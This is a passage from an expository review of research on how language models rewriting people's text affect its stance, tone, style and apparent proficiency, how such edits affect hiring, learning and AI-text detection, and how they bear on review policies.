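- "Make the following post more engaging";
- "Write a more polished version of the following post".

Making a post more engaging often means making it more emphatic, so a model given that prompt in particular may change how strong the opinion is.

To score a post, Tsirtsis and colleagues compared its embedding with the average embedding of posts that people had labeled as in favor, and with the average for posts labeled as against. If a and b are the two similarities, the score is

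x = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

where T is a constant that controls how sharply the score responds to a difference between them. A score of 1 means clearly in favor and 0 means clearly against. They combined the scores from five embedding models, which together identified the right side for 87% of the posts. The bias of an edit is the new score minus the old one, so an edit that moves a post from 0.60 to 0.75 has a bias of +0.15.

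For Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the average bias differed from zero on all six topics. Most of the other models showed similar patterns. Across models and topics, the bias was moderately correlated with the opinions the models gave when asked directly (r = 0.41). The main analysis excluded every edited post that the scorer placed on the other side, so it measures how strongly a post supports its own side. The results were similar when the researchers put those posts back. A press release from the Oxford Internet Institute describes the bias as altering the "direction" of users' messages, which could be misread as switching people's sides.

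Some of the bias may not be political. Gemma moved posts in favor of every topic except atheism, and the topics included both Clinton and Trump. Someone with firm political views would be unlikely to favor both. Making posts less hostile could produce this result, since a milder attack on either politician would look more like support. Atheism might be the exception because many posts against it praise God rather than attack anyone, so a more positive tone would move them further against it.

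Tsirtsis and colleagues checked whether their scores responded to opinions. When they gave the models a conservative viewpoint to adopt, the bias in favor of abortion weakened and sometimes reversed. This shows that the scorer can detect a change of opinion, but not that the bias they found without an assigned viewpoint is a change of opinion. The scorer still relies on embeddings, even though the researchers instructed the embedding models to focus on stance.

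Even a slight bias could matter if the same model edits posts for millions of people. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this with a model of a social network in which people repeatedly average their own starting opinion with the edited opinions of others. Suppose each person gives their starting opinion a weight of λ, and each edit keeps a share m of the posted opinion and replaces the rest with the model's preferred one. If everyone starts with the same opinion, it follows from their equations that

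final shift = shift from one edit × (1 − λ) / (1 − (1 − λ)m)

With m at 0.9 and λ at 0.2, the final shift is nearly three times the shift from one edit. With λ at 0.5, it is slightly smaller than the shift from one edit. The bias therefore grows only if people are fairly easily influenced. This version also assumes that the model edits every post. The workshop version of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* reports that simple changes to the instructions can control the bias, much as stricter prompts reduce overcorrection.

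### Emotion in rephrased text

Studies disagree about whether models make writing more or less emotional. Wang, Eshghi, Ding and Gopal had language models rephrase Twitter posts about climate change. According to ScienceBlog, the rephrased posts were much less emotionally intense, whichever model the researchers used and however they worded the request. This evidence is again about rephrasing, which gives a model much more freedom than correction does. Warwick Business School's *How generative AI distorts human sentiment* says further work is needed to see whether other features, such as sentence structure, also change.

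Abdulhai and colleagues reported the opposite for the essays on self-driving cars. When the models made general revisions, the share of positive words rose by 37–54% and the share of negative words by 24–38%, while the students' revisions usually changed each category of emotion by less than 5%. They write in the introduction that the models "roughly" doubled both kinds of sentiment, but these figures show smaller increases.

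Both findings could be correct, because they come from different measures. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words from a list that links each word to emotions, regardless of context. Suppose someone posts *Wake up, people, we're running out of time!!!* and a model changes it to *This serious threat demands urgent action*. The new version probably has more words from such a list, but it sounds calmer. The share of listed words can also rise just because a model cuts pronouns and words like *the*, leaving a larger proportion of nouns and adjectives that might be on the list.

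The starting texts differ as well. Posts about climate change are often angry or alarmed, while student essays are fairly restrained. A model that tends toward a moderately expressive tone would make the posts calmer and the essays livelier. Testing this would require running the same models and measures on both kinds of text.

Rephrasing seems less likely to hide whether a writer's attitude is positive or negative. In the study of Amazon reviews, a program could still identify the sentiment after language models had paraphrased them, and it did slightly better on GPT-4's paraphrases than on the originals. Even when the researchers used a chain of prompts to have GPT-4 remove the sentiment and keep the rest of the review, the program was still right 75.7% of the time. Human editors were about as good as GPT-4 at removing the sentiment.

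This doesn't contradict the result for climate posts, because a review can stay clearly negative while becoming less angry. But an unusually calm complaint may get a slower response than the customer wanted.

### Measures that could settle the disagreement

The student essays in Sung and colleagues' study would suit a better test. They all argue for a position, and each has a version from a professional proofreader and one from each of three models. Comparing these versions would show how much of a change in argument comes from correcting errors and how much comes from the model. The test would require running the models again with the proofreaders' ban on rewriting, which the original prompt left out.

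The most direct measure would be to list each essay's claims and have judges who don't know who made the correction mark whether each claim is still there, has reversed, or has become stronger or weaker. They would catch the confusion of *perks* and *cons* at once. A program could first check whether the old and new versions of a claim imply each other, as Shu and colleagues did when they trained their rewriting model, but it might miss a deleted *perhaps*.

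Detecting changes to hedges such as *perhaps*, *may* and *I believe* requires comparing each sentence with its original. gpt-5-mini added hedges to some claims and removed them from others, and these changes could cancel out in a total for the whole essay. The same applies to *not* and other negations. A count of negations would also miss the reversed argument about self-driving cars, where *do not outweigh* stayed unchanged.

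Readers are probably a better guide to tone than word lists. In their main study, Röttger and colleagues collected about 2.9 million ratings of 10,008 paragraphs, roughly 290 per paragraph. The ratings recorded readers' impressions of the writers and their opinions. The researchers used them to train programs that steer a model away from distorting a writer's stance. If those programs work on student essays, researchers could use them to compare thousands of corrections and have human readers check only a sample.

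Readers can only report the impression a text gives them, so the writers should take part too. They could look at both versions of each claim that the judges marked as changed and say which one they meant, rather than approving a finished essay.

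## When rewriting helps the writer and when it harms

How much a change of wording matters depends on the text. Deleting *perhaps* from a student's conclusion removes part of her argument, but the same deletion would probably improve a web designer's job profile. Measures of vocabulary and meaning can't show which changes are worth making. That requires evidence about how the tools affect the people who use them. Much of this evidence comes from tools that did either more or less than a chatbot does when asked to proofread.

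### Job applicants

The largest trial took place in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT was released. An online marketplace for freelance work randomly gave half of its 480,948 new jobseekers a writing assistant while they filled in their profiles, which serve as their résumés. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) describe the results in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*. The assistant underlined mistakes and showed a suggested fix when the writer hovered over one. It also gave advice on clarity, tone and style, such as replacing *Rooms that are tiny* with *Tiny rooms*. The writer decided whether to accept each suggestion.

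In their first month, 3.3% of the jobseekers with the assistant found work, compared with 3.1% of those without it. That is a relative increase of 8%, with a margin of error from 3% to 13%. Among the roughly 97,000 people who had the assistant and completed a profile, about 240 more found work than would have without it.

The edits behind this gain seem to have been small. The average résumé was 70 words long, and 96% of them were spelled correctly. The assistant raised that share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, or about one more correctly spelled word in every 16 résumés. It had larger effects on commonly confused words and unnatural word combinations. But the researchers saw only the finished résumés, not the suggestions, so they can't tell whether correcting errors or polishing style made the difference.

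Van Inwegen and colleagues were more interested in why employers care about good writing. It may show ability, in which case the assistant would have helped weaker workers pass for stronger ones and left employers disappointed. Or clear writing may just make an applicant's abilities easier to see. After each job, employers privately rated the worker out of ten, and the average was 8.84 for both groups. The researchers take this as support for the second explanation.

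The ratings are weaker evidence than the hiring figures. Only about one in 14 hires in the assisted group was an extra hire. If employers had rated those workers a full point lower than the rest, the group's average would have dropped by only 0.07, which is within the margin of error. The researchers calculate that they could have detected a much smaller difference among the extra hires, but that seems inconsistent with these numbers.

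The trial also doesn't show what happens when every applicant has such a tool. The researchers acknowledge that some of the extra hires may have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants. The advantage may also have shrunk now that anyone can ask a chatbot for help.

### Scientists and their readers

Scientists who write in a second language can use a language model to turn awkward English into fluent English. The evidence that this helps them publish is observational. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) followed authors on three preprint servers, websites where researchers post papers before journals publish them. It dated each author's adoption of language models from the first paper whose wording showed statistical signs of their use, then compared the author's output with that of similar researchers who hadn't adopted them. Among authors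 with Asian names, whom the study used as a rough stand-in for non-native speakers, adoption was associated with 43% more papers on arXiv and 89% more on both bioRxiv and SSRN.

These are very large increases, and the models may not have caused all of them. Authors may take up a new tool when they already have several papers to finish. An author also has to submit a paper to count as an adopter, so adoption could coincide with busy periods. The method detects only papers in which a model left visible traces. A light proofread would leave few, so the authors counted as adopters probably let a model rewrite or draft their text. The figures also don't show that the additional papers were good.

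*Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) similarly found that as non-native authors' vocabulary became more complex, their yearly output tended to improve relative to that of native speakers. But according to the study, denser scientific prose may be harder for people outside the field to follow, so rewriting that helps an author may disadvantage some of her readers.

Rewriting can also make a text easier to understand. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Google researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either difficult texts or versions that a language model had simplified. The 31 texts covered subjects such as medical research, law and finance. Readers of the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions and rated the task about a third of a point easier on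 a five-point scale.

This is good evidence that rewriting can help readers, though the gain is modest. We can infer little about proofreading from it, because Google's researchers built their system to simplify text while losing as little information as possible. The models that corrected learners' essays instead shifted the vocabulary toward rarer and more abstract words.

### What learners later write without help

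Davis and colleagues take from Nicholls the argument that minimal edits suit teaching because they show a learner how to fix an error instead of how to avoid it. This argument comes from teaching practice. Testing it requires checking what learners later write without help, and the trials that do this are small.

Teachers call a full rewrite of a learner's text a reformulation. The learner compares it with her own version and tries to notice the differences. Reformulations were rare in classrooms because they took a skilled writer a long time, but a chatbot can produce one in seconds.

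*Direct vs. Reformulation Feedback through ChatGPT on EFL Learners’ Writings* (2025) compared reformulation with direct correction, which gives the learner the right form for each error. In the study, 27 university students wrote a draft, revised it right after getting ChatGPT's feedback, and revised it again two weeks later without help. Both kinds of feedback improved the first revision. Reformulation continued to bring gains in the second, mainly in content and vocabulary.

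Neither kind of feedback significantly improved grammar. This is strange, because copying ChatGPT's corrections into a draft should have improved its grammar at once. Perhaps the students didn't copy them, or the sample was too small to detect a difference. The students also revised the same text each time, so those who did better after two weeks may have remembered particular phrases without being able to use them in a new essay.

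Guo (2024) reported a less favorable result for reformulation in *The Effects of AI-generated Reformulation Text as a Form of Feedback*, a master's dissertation at Oxford. Sixty university students wrote an argumentative essay, revised it and then rewrote it. Half of the design matches the Korean-published study above, but Guo included a control group who corrected their own work. ChatGPT's reformulations didn't raise scores significantly more than self-correction did, though the students who received them noticed more features of the language.

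Within that group, students who accepted more of ChatGPT's changes improved their scores more, especially for organization. Adopting more of a better-organized text almost inevitably produces a better-organized essay, so the higher scores don't show that the students learned to organize their next one.

A larger trial tested the use of AI for both studying and writing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a random half use AI. A week later, all the students wrote another essay on the topic without help, and graders rated the AI group's essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. Style and clarity were among the aspects that improved most.

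The benefit depended on how students used the AI. Those who had it explain things kept their advantage, while those who had it write for them submitted better essays on the day but did no better than the control group a week later. This fits the worry that learners gain little from text they didn't write. However, students chose how to use the AI, and very few had it do all the work. About 70% of the AI group used it, and Contractor and Reyes classified 9% of those users, roughly seven people, as relying on it entirely.

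Only 23% of the students with access asked ChatGPT to edit their writing, so the trial isn't a test of proofreading either. None of these three studies tested hints, such as underlining *searches the way* and leaving the learner to find the missing preposition. Contractor and Reyes mention a trial in Turkish high schools in which GPT-4 gave hints instead of solutions, but the subject was mathematics. We therefore don't yet know the best way to correct a learner's English with a language model, and these results give no strong reason to prefer either minimal edits or reformulation.

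### How a correction inflates apparent proficiency

A language examiner reads an essay partly to find out how well its writer can use the language. Varied and unusual vocabulary is a normal sign of an advanced learner, and both teachers and automatic scoring programs rely on it. Suppose a student uses *good* six times because she knows few alternatives. If a model changes three of these to *beneficial*, *valuable* and *rewarding*, the essay contains evidence of a vocabulary she doesn't have.

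Sung and colleagues could check for this because they knew their students' proficiency, mostly from standard tests such as TOEFL. In the original essays, stronger students scored higher on the vocabulary measures. After the models corrected the essays, the differences between levels shrank, and in some cases disappeared. Someone judging the students by those measures would then have trouble telling weaker students from stronger ones.

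Human proofreading also makes writers seem more proficient, since it removes their errors. Sung and colleagues note that some lecturers already regarded it as dishonest in assessed work. But a carefully corrected essay by a beginner still uses a beginner's words, so a teacher can see roughly how much English the student knows, while a model's version hides that too.

The vocabulary changes were measured, but the higher grades are inferred, because nobody graded the essays. *Catch a whiff* might impress some graders, while others might find it out of place and mark it down. To test this cheaply, examiners could grade all five versions of each essay without knowing who had corrected them.

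### AI detectors and polished text

Teachers and editors who suspect that a text isn't the writer's own may run it through a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote it. A student who used AI only to correct her grammar could then be accused of cheating. Early detectors also flagged writing by learners who had used no AI.

Liang's Stanford dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2026), describes 2023 tests of seven AI-text detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an exam for non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors classified 61% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary to sound more like a native speaker's, the average fell to 12%.

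The cause was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Many early detectors treated predictable text as machine-made, and people with a small vocabulary write predictably. ChatGPT's edits made the essays harder to predict. This seems to conflict with the idea that models rewrite toward more probable wording, but the prompt had asked for richer words.

Newer detectors are much better. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on peer reviews, which are researchers' assessments of each other's papers. The reviews dated from 2017 or earlier, so no chatbot had written or edited them. Several language models then polished them for grammar, flow and clarity, with instructions to keep the structure, meaning and technical content.

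| Text | Detector | Classed as AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL practice essays, unedited | Average of seven, 2023 | 61% |
| The same essays with richer words from ChatGPT | Average of seven, 2023 | 12% |
| American eighth-graders' essays, unedited | Average of seven, 2023 | 5% |
| The same essays with simpler words from ChatGPT | Average of seven, 2023 | 57% |
| Peer reviews, unedited | Pangram / GPTZero | 0% / 1% |
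| Peer reviews polished by a model | Pangram / GPTZero | 3.1% / 3.4% |
| Peer reviews written by a model | Pangram / GPTZero | 98.3% / 95.8% |

Even a false alarm rate of 3% can affect many reviews at a large conference. One conference received over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had polished their text with a model, about 2,250 of those reviews would have been wrongly flagged as AI-written. The rate varied with the model that did the polishing. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

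The type of editing also matters. Saha and colleagues found similar false alarms when a model translated the reviews or followed more personal instructions, but not when the edits resembled Grammarly's, so light correction seems fairly safe from the best detectors. Trying to hide a heavier edit can backfire. GPTZero classed 66% of the polished reviews as AI-written after they had been reworked by a commercial "humanizer", a tool that rewords text to evade detection.

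Other detectors do much worse. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports that detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of texts that GPT-4o had only minimally polished. The rate depended on the detector, and students can't control which one their university uses. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) describes the same difficulty in Arabic.

Liang used word frequencies to estimate how much of the text in a collection of reviews, rather than in any single review, a model had written or substantially changed. After ChatGPT's release, adjectives such as *commendable* and *meticulous* became many times more common in reviews for one conference, and the estimate rose as high as 17% for some conferences. Liang also had ChatGPT proofread reviews, and concluded that proofreading alone could not explain the increase. The models in Sung and colleagues' study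 did add many adjectives, but they were editing essays by learners, whose English gave the models more to change.

### Rules that allow polishing

Many publishers and conferences let reviewers use language models to paraphrase or correct grammar, as long as the arguments are the reviewers' own. Saha and colleagues list the publisher Taylor & Francis and the machine-learning conference ICLR among them. Another conference, ICML, banned any use of the models in reviewing in 2025.

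The boundary between wording and content is sensible, but a reviewer can cross it by accident. Saha and colleagues found that models asked only to polish a review sometimes added new points. This happened more often when the reviewer attached the paper, didn't explicitly ask the model to preserve the technical content, or set a word limit longer than the draft, since models tended to write up to the limit. Pangram classed around 20% of the reviews polished under such loose instructions as AI-written. Those reviews were not wholly machine-made, but some did contain opinions the reviewer never held.

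Authors can face penalties too. In 2026, a NeurIPS track rejected 178 submissions (18%) for substantial AI use. The organizers relied partly on the share of each paper's passages that Pangram flagged, and the strictest threshold was half. Polishing alone should rarely produce that result. If a paper has ten passages and each has an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least five false alarms is about five in a million. But false alarms within a paper may not be independent. Saha and colleagues point out that a writer whose style triggers one may trigger others.

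These rules assume that correcting language does not change the content. A reviewer can follow them most reliably by asking for minimal edits and comparing the result with the draft.

### Sounding like oneself

A writer who dislikes a model's style can edit the text afterwards. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, April 2026) tested how well this works. In the study, 81 people wrote texts in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. They wrote some of the texts entirely themselves. For others, they listed the details to include, a model wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they edited it until it sounded like them.

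The edits moved the drafts toward each person's style, as measured by LUAR, the program that recognized bloggers in Malik and Awan's study. But the edited texts were still much closer to the model's style than to the participants' own. They also resembled other people's edited texts more than they resembled the same person's unaided writing.

On average, the participants judged their edited texts to be as true to their style as the ones they had written alone. Afterwards, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work from a model's draft for this kind of writing, while 20 would rather write alone.

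The study starts from generated text, so its findings apply more to ghostwriting than to proofreading. Someone who asks for a correction starts with her own sentences and may have far fewer of the model's to undo. The gap measured with LUAR may also be too large, because the participants' unaided and edited texts were written for different tasks. The people who wrote the vows are entitled to decide whether they sound right, however a program scores them.

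Some of their changes show what a correction can take away. They replaced *cozy* with *comfortable* and *assistance* with *help*, and cut *an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds* to *an amazing man*. Typos and unusual punctuation, which an ordinary grammar check would remove first, made the texts more recognizably theirs.

### Dialects and World Englishes

Several participants changed American spellings to British ones, which was a small nuisance for them. The wider problem is that much of what is wrong in one variety of English is right in another. Many people in Scotland say that a car *needs washed*, and many people in Indian offices say that they *prepone* a meeting when they move it to an earlier time. A model that treats American usage as the standard would correct both, and the writer might conclude that her own English is faulty.

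*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* argues that a model revising a non-native speaker's writing is likely to push it toward American norms, because models learn mostly from English text, in which Standard American English dominates. This is a plausible inference rather than a measurement. One example is the Hindi speaker's essay in Uluslu and colleagues' study, where the paraphrase dropped a correct *As we know*.

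A direct test would give models correct sentences from several varieties of English and count how many they change. The results would also depend on what the writer asks for. Unless the writer says so, the text alone doesn't show whether *needs washed* is a slip or a Scot's normal usage, and a writer applying to an American company may want it changed even if it is normal usage.

### What separates help from harm

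Rewriting is safest for someone who can judge the result. An experienced scientist will probably notice if a model turns *suggests* into *proves*, while a beginner may not know the difference. The evidence for this is indirect. It comes from non-native speakers in earlier interviews who couldn't assess the tone of a paraphrase, writers in Röttger and colleagues' study who approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme, and people who felt that a model's wedding vows sounded like them. No trial has compared outcomes for writers who can judge the changes and writers who can't. Even a capable writer may not check every change, since most commercial writing tools let users accept all suggestions at once by default (*Think Before You Accept*, 2026).

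The risk of harm also depends on how much the exact words matter. Changing *may* to *must* in a contract creates an obligation, but the choice of synonym for *experienced* in a job profile probably won't matter to anyone. This argument rests mostly on what such texts are for. The studies of edited essays and peer reviews show that models sometimes change or add claims, but they didn't track whether anyone suffered a loss as a result.

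When a text is used to judge the writer's ability, whether help is fair depends on what is being tested. The freelance employers mostly wanted designers, administrators and programmers, and better-written profiles don't seem to have misled them much, though the ratings don't rule this out. A language examiner is testing the English itself, so the same help would defeat the purpose. About a sixth of the jobseekers offered writing as their main service, and employers' ratings of those workers alone would be a useful test of when help becomes unfair. For examinations, the only evidence is measured changes in vocabulary, and the effect on grades is still an assumption.

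Finally, whether a rewrite helps depends on how unclear the original is. The résumé assistant improved spelling only among jobseekers in the lower half for spelling, since the others had few mistakes to correct. But GPT-3 changed the meaning of Swedish learners' sentences most often at the level where they contained the most errors. The writers with the most to gain from a rewrite are therefore also the most likely to get one that changes their meaning, and they may be the least able to notice. A fluent writer with two typos is less likely to have her meaning changed, but she would gain almost nothing from a rewrite and could lose her own style.
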